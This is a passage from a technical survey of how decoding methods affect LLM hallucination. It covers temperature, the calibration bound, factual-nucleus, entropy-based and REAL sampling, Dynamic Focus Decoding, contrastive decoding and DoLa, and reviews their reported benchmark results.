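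But the experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly at a temperature of 0. This excluded every question where the model's preferred answer was wrong and nearly every question where it lacked the fact, so accuracy could only fall. The experiment shows how reliably a model repeats a correct answer at higher temperatures. It doesn't show how many errors a lower temperature would prevent on ordinary questions.

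*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,094 questions about little-known details on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27. The results include every question, whatever the model answered. An answer fails if it gives neither documented version or adds a false one. The table shows the share of failed answers for four open models.

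| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.5% | 30.4% |

Between a fifth and a third of the answers failed even at a temperature of 0, where sampling can't pick a less probable token. Some of these were abstentions, which also count as failures. The net change could be small partly because sampling corrects some answers while spoiling others, since it sometimes leads to a right answer when the most probable token is wrong. Three of the models normally run with top-p at 0.95, which would have removed the least probable tokens at both temperatures. Still, a temperature of 0 prevented at most about one failure in 18.

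Answers based on a supplied document are about as stable. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), the similarity between most models' answers and the reference answers changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older model, whose similarity score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports a much larger test of 35 open models at four temperatures. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, generated the documents from a database and included questions about people and things that appear nowhere in them, so any specific answer to those questions is a fabrication. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the median model fabricated an answer to roughly a quarter of these questions, even at its best temperature. Choosing tokens differently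 did little to prevent these errors about missing facts.

A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. One of the higher temperatures produced the least fabrication in 53% of them, and Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. That conclusion is too strong because the comparison is between one temperature and the best of three others, so a higher one would do best at least half the time even if temperature made no difference. The effects were also small. At the shortest document length, overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between a model's best and worst temperatures, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

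Temperatures above 1 reduce accuracy more, but much of the loss isn't hallucination. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 open models on math problems and on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. When the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six models, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or contained no answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of finished but wrong answers did not rise.

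A reader would notice most of these failures, unlike a fluent falsehood, but an automatic grader may miss them. On the math problems, incoherent text usually contained some number, which the grader marked as a wrong answer. If a study reports only accuracy at high temperatures, its readers can therefore mistake incoherent text for false belief. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1, the range most systems use, top-p and similar methods did not improve the results of models that had kept their accuracy. However, La Rosa used only 50 questions per task and so could not rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

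### Errors that lead to further errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues studied how one wrong token leads to others in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, both now long outdated (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023). They asked the models 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities.

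Both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working anything out. With greedy decoding, GPT-4 was wrong on 83% of the questions and ChatGPT on 60%. They then supported their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When Zhang and colleagues asked about such claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own as false and ChatGPT 67%. The first word of the answer therefore led the models to make claims that they could often identify as false.

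Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 did not help, as GPT-4 was still wrong on 82% of the questions and ChatGPT on 59%. Top-p sampling narrows the choice to the most likely tokens, so a model that already favors "No" becomes even more likely to start with it. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the error rates to 4% and 9%, because the model then writes out the steps before it answers. Snowballing still occurred, since 55 of the 58 answers that GPT-4 still got wrong contained a claim it could recognize as false.

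The high error rates warrant some caution because every number in the test was prime, and the right answer to all the other questions was "No". A model that always gave the same answer could therefore do very badly or very well without any reasoning.

Snowballing adds errors to answers that are already wrong, but it doesn't make wrong answers more common. In the example with ten factual tokens, the chance that all ten are right stays at 60%, because it depends only on the 5% risk of error at each token when everything before it is right. But if each later factual token has a 50% chance of being wrong after the first error, an answer with any errors contains 3.5 on average, instead of 1.2.

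*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to association, in which a false statement in the text strengthens the link to further false ones. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models correct errors already in their output. On a set based on school math problems, four large open models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba corrected the errors 24% to 58% of the time at a temperature of 0, and a temperature of 0.6 did not change the conclusion. A sampling method is therefore most likely to work at the token where the first error would appear. After that, the system may have to delete the token and start again from there.

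### A limit for calibrated models

Some hallucination would remain even if the training text contained no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Their simplest result makes these assumptions:

- The training data consist of $n$ independently drawn documents, each with at most one such fact, and all the facts are true.
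- Possible false statements far outnumber true ones.
- Among the statements missing from the training data, none is more likely to be true than another.

The result also depends on calibration, here in a different sense from the calibration of confidence scores. If a calibrated model produces each of a group of statements with a certain probability, those statements must on average be equally common in real text. Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99%,

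$$\text{hallucination rate} \ \ge\ \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$. It estimates how often new text will state a fact that is not in the training data, because a data set in which many facts appear only once probably lacks many others. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements that are not in its training data. Almost all of these statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

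Suppose 20 million facts appear exactly once in 100 million training documents, and there are a million falsehoods for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates at least 19.9% of the time (0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.0007). The bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than $\widehat{MF}$.

The formula is less useful when a fact has few false alternatives. A birthday has only 364, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues later extended the theorem to prompts and "I don't know" answers, with a much smaller penalty of 2/364. For 100 million training examples, a fifth of them about birthdays that appear only once, their version gives a minimum error rate of 18%. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the original bound with weaker assumptions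 becomes vacuous once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

The theorem applies to the final system's output distribution. Ordinary training pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that systematically gave likely statements too much or too little probability could lower its training loss by rescaling those probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 1 keeps the model's distribution as it is. Greedy decoding, top-p and abstention all change it, which can increase the miscalibration term and weaken the bound. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never hallucinates but is badly calibrated. Training after the initial stage also changes calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less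 so afterwards, so the theorem gives a weaker bound for chat models than for their base models.

Giving up calibration can reduce errors, but it doesn't always. When the most likely token is wrong, greedy decoding is uncalibrated and produces an error every time. If a birthday is missing from the training data, no decoding method can recover it. Decoding can at most move probability from the 365 dates to "I don't know".

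Many common hallucinations also fall outside the theorem. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent references to books and articles, whose titles usually appear many times in the training data. The same goes for a summary that contradicts its source, because the system can check it against the source. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that other impossibility proofs, which rely on functions that no computer can calculate, do not prevent developers from making hallucinations so rare that they hardly matter in practice.

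## Limiting the candidate tokens when a hallucination is likely

A strict top-p threshold prevents many errors caused by sampling an unlikely token, but it applies at every token, so it also removes good candidates where several continuations are fine. A better rule would be strict at a birthplace or a date and lenient at the start of a sentence. Researchers have tried this by changing the threshold or the temperature from token to token. Their methods keep the model's ranking of the tokens, so they can't help when the top token is wrong.

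### A threshold that falls during each sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, proposed an early rule of this kind, factual-nucleus sampling. They assumed that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early in it. Their example is the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister". Nothing is wrong with it as far as "is", but from there only a few continuations are true. They therefore lower the top-p threshold as the sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence, it is

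$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\ p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $p$ is the starting threshold, $\lambda$ is the factor by which it shrinks at each token, and $\omega$ is its lower limit. With $p$ and $\lambda$ at 0.9 and $\omega$ at 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth, 0.35 for the tenth, and 0.3 from the twelfth on. The threshold returns to 0.9 after a full stop. An abbreviation such as "Dr." would presumably reset it too, just before a name.

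To test the rule, Lee and colleagues built FactualityPrompts, a set of 16,000 opening sentences, half true and half false. A model continues each one, and software compares the result with Wikipedia. The table gives results on the true openings for a long-outdated model with 1.3 billion weights. Variety is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same opening.

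| Decoding | Names not in the Wikipedia article | Continuations Wikipedia supports | Variety | Repetitive endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, lower limit 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, lower limit 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling produced nearly as few unsupported names as greedy decoding and kept much more variety. Some of this gain comes from a lower average threshold, so it is fairer to compare the method with ordinary top-p at lower settings. Lee and colleagues did this for settings from 0.3 to 0.9 and found that their rule produced fewer unsupported names at the same level of variety. When Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model, the rule beat top-p only at settings with little variety. They also note that the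 rule's assumption may fail in other languages or in computer code.

The count of unsupported names is a rough measure, because a true name missing from the article counts as an error. On 200 continuations, it correlated at −0.77 with the verdicts of one of the paper's authors, but only at −0.46 with a majority vote that included two paid workers.

The paper's lowest error rate, 14.5%, came from combining further training with factual-nucleus sampling in a model with 530 billion weights. The model's error rate was 33.3% at the start. Further training reduced it to 18.3% with ordinary top-p sampling, and switching to factual-nucleus sampling reduced it by another 3.8 points.

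### Using the shape of the distribution

A rule based on position ignores the model's uncertainty at a given token. Entropy measures that uncertainty, but it can be high for good or bad reasons, so researchers disagree about whether the software should sample more or less freely when entropy is high.

*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares rules that make sampling more random when the model is uncertain with rules that make it less random. Entropy-dependent temperature (EDT) raises the temperature as entropy grows, and min-p sampling admits more candidates when the top token is less probable. The paper's own rule, Greedy-Threshold, does the reverse by taking the top token whenever its probability is below 0.3, and otherwise leaves sampling unchanged.

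The Greedy-Threshold paper argues that in math and reasoning, a low probability for the most likely token usually marks a gap in the model's knowledge. One test allowed sampling only at steps where this probability fell in a chosen range, and used greedy decoding everywhere else. Sampling at the least confident steps did not improve the majority vote over several answers, while sampling where the probability was between 0.3 and 0.6 improved it most. Greedy-Threshold raised the share of correct answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, from 56.1% to 59.9% on a math competition's 2025 problems and from 48.7% to 55.2% on its 2024 problems.

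Other results in the same paper make it less clear that sampling less is the right response to uncertainty. On GSM8K, the school math problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B got 30.2% right by majority vote over eight unrestricted samples, 31.2% with Greedy-Threshold and 40.2% with EDT. A fixed rule that drops every token with a probability below 5% reached 39.2%. For this small model, removing improbable tokens seems to have mattered more than how the rule responded to uncertainty.

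Math problems also usually have one right answer, so a strict rule does little harm. In ordinary prose, it would also restrict harmless choices, because it treats the four ways to begin a sentence the same as the four cities in the previous section.

The same is true of p-less sampling, which Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, designed to work without any setting to tune. It keeps each token whose probability is at least

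$$L = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If the model's probabilities are accurate, $L$ is the chance that sampling picks the right token. For the four cities, $L$ is 48%, so only Honolulu remains. But the rule also keeps only "Barack" from the four ways to begin the sentence, and it would keep only "Chicago" if Chicago were the top candidate. If a model gives all 365 birthdays the same probability, $L$ is 1/365 and every date remains.

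Tan and colleagues tested p-less sampling on reasoning and story writing, but not on factual accuracy. Averaged over temperatures from 0.5 to 2, Mistral 7B was 56% accurate on GSM8K with p-less sampling, 52% with min-p and 44% with top-p. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 93%, 92% and 87%. For the two smaller models they tested, p-less sampling's advantage came mainly at temperatures of 1 and above. La Rosa's results suggest that at temperatures above 1, other methods lose much of their accuracy because they produce incoherent text, not fluent falsehoods.

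The story-writing results are similar. An automatic judge compared stories that Llama 2 7B wrote using p-less or top-p sampling with stories it wrote using unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, p-less stories won 66% of the time and top-p stories never won. At a temperature of 1, top-p stories won more often than p-less stories (62% to 55%), although there were only 100 prompts.

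### How uncertain the model should be

A model can be uncertain about the next token because it lacks knowledge or because several tokens would fit. To distinguish the two, a rule needs an estimate of how uncertain a well-informed model would be at the same point. REAL sampling (Residual Entropy from Asymptotic Line), a method by Chang and colleagues, estimates this by comparing models of different sizes trained on the same text.

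Larger models are usually less uncertain about the next token. On Wikipedia text, the smallest Pythia model (70 million weights) had higher next-token entropy than the 6.9-billion-weight model in 90.2% of contexts. If the next token is the name of a movie's screenwriter, entropy should keep falling as models grow, because larger models have learned more names. At the start of a sentence it should fall very little, because even a perfect model could not predict which of many good openings comes next.

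For each context $c$, Chang and colleagues describe this fall with a curve. With $s$ for the logarithm of the number of weights, the entropy is

$$e_c(s) = z_c + b_c\left(\frac{a_{c,0.5}}{x^{0.5}} + \sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{a_{c,k}}{x^k}\right), \qquad x = \max\big(1,\ q_c(s-g_c)\big)$$

None of the parameters can be negative, so the curve never rises with size. As $s$ grows, $x$ grows too and the fractions shrink towards zero, which leaves $z_c$, the asymptotic entropy. It is an estimate of how uncertain an infinitely large model would be.

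Fitting a new curve at every token would mean running the whole family of models each time. Chang and colleagues instead train one small model to predict the curve's 15 parameters from the text:

1. Run seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, on 10 million lines from Wikipedia and other web pages, and record their next-token entropies.
2. Train a copy of the smallest model until the curves it predicts match those entropies as closely as possible.
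3. During generation, give the small model the last 40 tokens of text. Its curve provides the predicted entropy of the 6.9-billion-weight model, $e_c(s_N)$, and the asymptotic entropy, $z_c$.
4. Subtract to get the residual entropy, $RE_c = e_c(s_N) - z_c$, which is the part of the uncertainty that a better model would not have.
5. Sample the next token with top-p, using this threshold:

$$p_c = \exp\left(-\frac{RE_c}{T}\right)$$

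The user chooses $T$, which is separate from the temperature in the softmax. A higher $T$ moves every threshold closer to 1. Training does not require statements labeled as true or false.

Suppose the large model has an entropy of 3.0 at two different points in a text. (The formula requires natural logarithms, so this equals about 4.3 bits.)

| Next token | Entropy | Asymptotic entropy | Residual entropy | Threshold at T = 1 | Threshold at T = 2 |
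|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a screenwriter | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Start of a sentence | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

At $T = 2$, the software samples from the top 37% of the probability for the name and from the top 90% for the start of the sentence. A rule based on entropy alone would sample from the top 22% in both places, since $\exp(-3.0/2) \approx 0.22$.

The small model's forecasts are rough. Its predicted entropies had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the 6.9-billion-weight model, and it can't store facts such as how many people wrote each movie. But it can learn that entropy should be low where a name is expected and high at the start of a clause. In one example, it predicted a high residual entropy for "New", the first token of a name. It thus learns a more flexible version of what Lee and colleagues assumed about position. Its small size may even help,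 because it can't memorize the differences between similar contexts, so it averages out some of the noise in the measured entropies. Versions with 410 million and 1 billion weights did about equally well.

However, the method may not prevent hallucinations about facts missing from the training text, because residual entropy measures only the uncertainty that a larger model would lose. If Kalai's birthday is missing, as in the earlier example, larger models can't predict it either. The true curve is nearly flat, and the threshold should be close to 1, which leaves almost every date available. The small model might still predict a falling curve because the curves for better-known people's birthdays fall, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that with limited training text, even an infinitely large model might not produce the ideal distribution.

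### What the theorem guarantees

Chang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the threshold. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The true tokens all rank above the false ones. Their total probability is $g$, so $g$ is the ideal threshold.
- The true tokens have the right probabilities relative to one another, which are those of an infinitely large model.
- The estimate of the residual entropy is exact.

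Under these assumptions,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{RE}{T}\right) \le g^{1/T}$$

The proof splits the model's distribution into its true and false parts. Let $H_f$ be the entropy among the true tokens alone and $H_h$ the entropy among the false ones. By assumption, $H_f$ is also the asymptotic entropy. Subtracting it from the entropy of the whole distribution gives

$$RE = -\log g + (1-g)\left[H_h - H_f + \log\frac{g}{1-g}\right]$$

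The expression in square brackets can't be negative. Let $a$ be the smallest probability of any token within the true part and $b$ the largest within the false part. Since every true token outranks every false one, $ga \ge (1-g)b$. Entropy is at most $-\log a$ in the true part and at least $-\log b$ in the false part, so $H_h - H_f \ge \log(a/b) \ge \log\frac{1-g}{g}$, which cancels the last term in the brackets. So $RE \ge -\log g$, which means $\exp(-RE) \le g$. Raising both sides to the power $1/T$ gives the theorem.

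At $T = 1$, the threshold is never higher than $g$, so top-p stops before it reaches a false token. This is not guaranteed at higher $T$, because $g^{1/T}$ is larger than $g$. Suppose ten tokens have almost equal probabilities and the top five are true. Then $g$ is 0.5 and the residual entropy is $\log 2$. At $T = 1$ the threshold is 0.5, which keeps only the five true tokens. At $T = 2$ it is 0.71, which keeps eight tokens, three of them false. About 38% of draws are then false, compared with 50% without a threshold. Chang and colleagues used $T = 2$ when they asked people to rate the method's output.

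The theorem sets no lower limit on the threshold, so even at $T = 1$ the method may also discard true tokens. The theorem also doesn't apply when the top token is false. If the model gives Chicago 64.4% and Honolulu 23.7%, an exact estimate of the residual entropy would be 0.95 and the threshold would be 0.39 at $T = 1$, so the software would choose Chicago every time.

In open-ended text, a cutoff often can't cleanly separate valid tokens from invalid ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, had models finish a text after each of many candidate tokens, then asked a language model whether the results were grammatical and made sense, but not whether they were true. Valid and invalid tokens were so mixed in the ranking that even the best possible cutoff had to drop valid tokens or admit invalid ones. Larger models in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families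 did only slightly better than smaller ones.

When the valid answers form a closed list, a model can rank all of them above the invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state, and a rule given only the number of valid tokens at each step could separate valid from invalid tokens perfectly. Top-p and similar methods failed only because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. REAL sampling tries to correct this error, although few facts are as familiar to a model as the names of the states.

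### Tests of REAL sampling

Chang and colleagues compared REAL sampling with 13 other methods, including top-p, factual-nucleus sampling and six rules based on entropy. They used Pythia 6.9B and the FactualityPrompts benchmark, and the model wrote four continuations for each of 14,000 openings. Most of the methods have a setting that trades factuality for variety, so they tested each over a range of settings. At the same level of variety, REAL sampling produced more factual text than all the other methods that limit the candidates, and its advantage was usually larger when variety was low. Combined with contrastive decoding, which re-scores the tokens, it produced more factual text than greedy decoding and more varied text than top-p at 0.5.

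Two further tests support the idea behind the method. When Chang and colleagues set the threshold from the small model's predicted entropy alone, without the asymptotic entropy, the results got worse, especially at low variety. The results were much worse still when the threshold depended on the large model's own measured entropy. The small model also improved the factuality of OPT 6.7B and OpenLLaMA2 7B, although it had learned only from Pythia models.

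The human ratings are less conclusive. Two paid workers rated the next sentence for each of 100 true openings, giving 200 comparisons between REAL sampling and top-p at 0.6.

| Rating | REAL better | Tie | Top-p better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 29.5% | 53.5% | 17% |
| Factuality | 26% | 53.5% | 20.5% |
| Informativeness | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| Fluency | 24.5% | 58.5% | 17% |

Only the difference in the overall rating was statistically significant. The difference in factuality was 11 of the 200 comparisons, and the workers often disagreed, with a correlation of 0.37 between their factuality scores and 0.12 between their fluency scores. REAL sampling tied with contrastive decoding alone on the overall rating and did somewhat worse on factuality, with 22.5% wins and 31% losses. The two methods together beat top-p significantly on factuality, by 35.5% to 21.5%. The evidence that REAL sampling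 alone makes text more factual therefore comes mainly from the automatic comparison with Wikipedia.

Restricting sampling could make stories duller. To check this, Chang and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B complete 500 short stories with REAL sampling and used GPT-3.5 to compare the results with those from top-p at 0.5. REAL sampling won 52.6% of the comparisons overall and 53% on fluency. With 500 stories, such figures typically vary by about 2 points by chance, so this is close to a tie. The stories from REAL sampling were less repetitive (a score of 4.6, compared with 7.5 for top-p).

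The residual entropy is only slightly useful for detecting errors in finished text. Across three sets of true and false statements, a detector that used only perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to the model, scored 0.444 on average. Adding the residual entropy raised the score to 0.454. Adding it to a larger set of signals raised the score from 0.511 to 0.527, but Chang and colleagues chose the signals using the test results, which tends to inflate scores.

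Running the small model at every token increased decoding time by 11%, from 7.46 to 8.29 seconds. The researchers expect this increase to become negligible if both models run in parallel.

Pythia, OPT and OpenLLaMA2 are older base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. That training can change how uncertain a model is. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured the mismatch between a model's entropy and its prediction loss, and found that instruction training reduced it in the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 families but increased it in Llama 3, possibly because of a software bug. The curves from a family of base models may therefore be wrong for the chat models built on them. Li and colleagues cite REAL sampling as an example of the cautious approach they favor, but do not include it in their main comparisons on Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS.

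### Changing the temperature token by token

Dynamic Focus Decoding needs no second model and has been tested on somewhat newer models. The method, from *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the temperature according to how much each token seems to depend on factual knowledge. It estimates this from how the prediction changes across the model's layers. A model normally computes logits only from its final layer, but the same matrix can turn the hidden state of any earlier layer into a next-token distribution. The prediction tends to settle in earlier layers for words that follow from grammar, but often keeps changing until the upper layers for facts.

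With $p^{(i)}$ for the distribution from layer $i$ of $N$, the method averages the difference between the final distribution and each earlier one:

$$KA_t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_x p^{(N)}(x)\log\frac{p^{(N)}(x)}{p^{(i)}(x)}$$

The inner sum includes only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. The temperature for the next token is then

$$T_t = T_0 \times 2^{-KA_t/\sigma}$$

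The temperature halves each time $KA_t$ increases by $\sigma$, and $T_0$ is set so that an average $KA_t$ gives a temperature of 1. If the average is 8 and $\sigma$ is 4, then $T_0$ is 4. A $KA_t$ of 10 then gives a temperature of 0.71, and a $KA_t$ of 6 gives 1.41. In the Honolulu example, the right answer would have a probability of 76% at a temperature of 0.71 and 54% at 1.41.

The signal can be higher for a function word than for a fact. In a response about Isaac Newton from Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between layer 15 and the final layer was higher for "Newton" (11.5) than for "was" (7.6), as intended, but it was also higher for "of" in "laws of motion" than for "England", the answer to the question.

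Luo and colleagues nevertheless found small improvements on many tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B gave answers that were both true and informative 44.2% of the time, compared with 40.3% with ordinary top-p. When it continued Wikipedia articles, the measured share of its claims that were supported rose from 47.3% to 48.5%. Its outputs also became more varied in these tests, which would not happen with a lower fixed temperature. The table gives accuracy with a sampling method similar to top-p on 500 StrategyQA questions, which require several steps of reasoning.

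| Model | Fixed temperature of 1 | Dynamic Focus Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.3% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| MPT-7B | 25.7% | 29.6% |

All five models improved, but by at most 20 questions in 500. MPT-7B's scores on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions are well below chance, apparently because many of its outputs contained no usable answer. Some of its gain may therefore come from better-formed answers rather than more accurate ones.

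The baseline also favors the new method. Luo and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on separate questions but kept the ordinary methods at a temperature of 1 in the main experiments. On TruthfulQA they also tried fixed temperatures of 0.8 and 1.2, and their method still helped. They did not report a comparison with lower temperatures or greedy decoding. That comparison would show more clearly whether the gain comes from choosing the right tokens or from sampling less randomly at most factual tokens.

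The method adds between 1% and 7% more computation, depending on the model and the length of the text. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct false information a model has learned in training. Where it lowers the temperature, it makes such errors more frequent.

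## Re-scoring tokens by comparing two predictions

The methods in the previous section keep the model's ranking of the tokens, so "Chicago" stays ahead of "Honolulu" if the model ranks it first. Contrastive decoding can reverse that order. It computes a second prediction for the same token, using a method that should be less reliable, and favors tokens that are more probable in the first prediction than in the second. A guess from habit or loose association should be about equally probable in both, whereas a fact should be more probable in the first.

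### A large model and a small one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" from the same family, such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M, both long outdated. The score of a token $x$ is

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x)$$

A plausibility rule first discards every token for which

$$p_{\text{expert}}(x) < \alpha \max_w p_{\text{expert}}(w)$$

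With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to stay in the running.

Suppose that in the earlier case, where the model wrongly favors Chicago, a smaller model favors it even more. Applying a softmax to the scores makes each token's new probability proportional to the ratio of its two original probabilities.

| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | New probability |
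|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 64.4% | 70% | 0.92 | 24% |
| Honolulu | 23.7% | 10% | 2.37 | 61% |
| Jakarta | 8.7% | 15% | 0.58 | 15% |
| Boston | 3.2% | 5% | Discarded | 0% |

Honolulu is now first. Boston falls below the cutoff of 6.4%.

Without the plausibility rule, the score can favor nonsense. In one of the paper's examples, the token "NetMessage" has a probability of about 3 in a billion under the expert and 8 in 100 trillion under the amateur. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is roughly 40,000, which gives the token a score of 10.6, far above that of any sensible token. The score can also be too low when the right token is obvious. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006, and many bad continuations score higher. The rule solves this too, because no other token can reach a tenth of 0.99, which leaves "orn" as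 the only candidate.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues wanted more coherent text, and human raters preferred the method to top-p on coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse. They did not measure whether the text was true. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested the method's truthfulness in *DoLa*, using the first LLaMA models, with the 7-billion-weight model as the amateur. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers from the 33-billion-weight model rose from 62.5% to 81.5%. But TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful, and the share of "I have no comment" replies rose from 38% to 63%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model was better at following the prompt, which suggested that reply. The contrast amplifies every difference between the two models, whether or not it concerns knowledge. On the school math problems in GSM8K, accuracy with the same pair fell from 33.8% to 28.4%,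 perhaps because the small model could already reason a little and the subtraction removed some of that ability.

Contrasting two models can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which models are used. In *Uncertainty-Aware Contrastive Decoding*, Lee, Park and colleagues report results on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA using MC1, the share of questions on which the model scores the right answer highest. With Llama 2, contrasting the 13-billion-weight chat model with the 7-billion one lowered MC1 from 37.8% to 28.2%. With Llama 3.2, contrasting the 3-billion model with the 1-billion one raised it from 36.8% to 44.4%.

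Their own method adjusts the weight of each model at every token, which raised the Llama 3.2 score to 50.1%. It computes the weights from the size of each model's logits and from the logits of the tokens chosen so far. This is an odd measure of confidence, because adding 5 to every logit changes the weights but leaves all the probabilities the same.

### Earlier layers of the same model

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) gets the weaker prediction from an earlier layer, so it needs no second model. As in Dynamic Focus Decoding, the model's output matrix turns the hidden state of any layer into a next-token distribution.

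Chuang and colleagues assume that facts emerge in the later layers. They asked LLaMA 7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and in which year. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the prediction was still changing in the last few layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the prediction had settled by the middle of the model. In another example, about the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes more probable in later layers. Subtracting an early layer's prediction would remove much of Seattle's advantage. The pattern has exceptions. In the Llama 3.1 response about Newton, the layers differed more for "of" than for "England".

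DoLa works as follows:

1. Choose a range of earlier layers, using separate questions. For the 32 layers of LLaMA 7B, the choice is between the lower half and the upper half, and only every second layer counts.
2. At each new token, compute a next-token distribution from each of these layers.
3. Pick the layer whose distribution has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from that of the final layer.
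4. Discard tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the final layer.
5. Score the others by $\log p_{\text{final}}(x) - \log p_{\text{early}}(x)$ and apply softmax.

For long outputs, Chuang and colleagues also added a repetition penalty, because DoLa sometimes made the model repeat its earlier sentences. The table gives the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, and accuracy on two reasoning tests.

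| Model | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, DoLa | StrategyQA, ordinary | StrategyQA, DoLa | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.9% | 40.8% | 60.1% | 64.1% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| LLaMA 13B | 32.4% | 44.6% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| LLaMA 33B | 31.7% | 49.1% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 33.8% | 35.5% |
| LLaMA 65B | 34.8% | 49.2% | 70.5% | 72.9% | 51.2% | 54.0% |

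DoLa's largest gain on TruthfulQA, for LLaMA 33B, came with more false answers. The model declined to answer 38% of the questions under ordinary decoding and 8% with DoLa. It gave more informative answers, but the share of untruthful answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model declined to comment under ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it said that they make it harder to hide. The other three models became more truthful. DoLa also corrected some factual errors, such as the date on which delegates signed the Declaration of Independence (2 August 1776, not 4 July).

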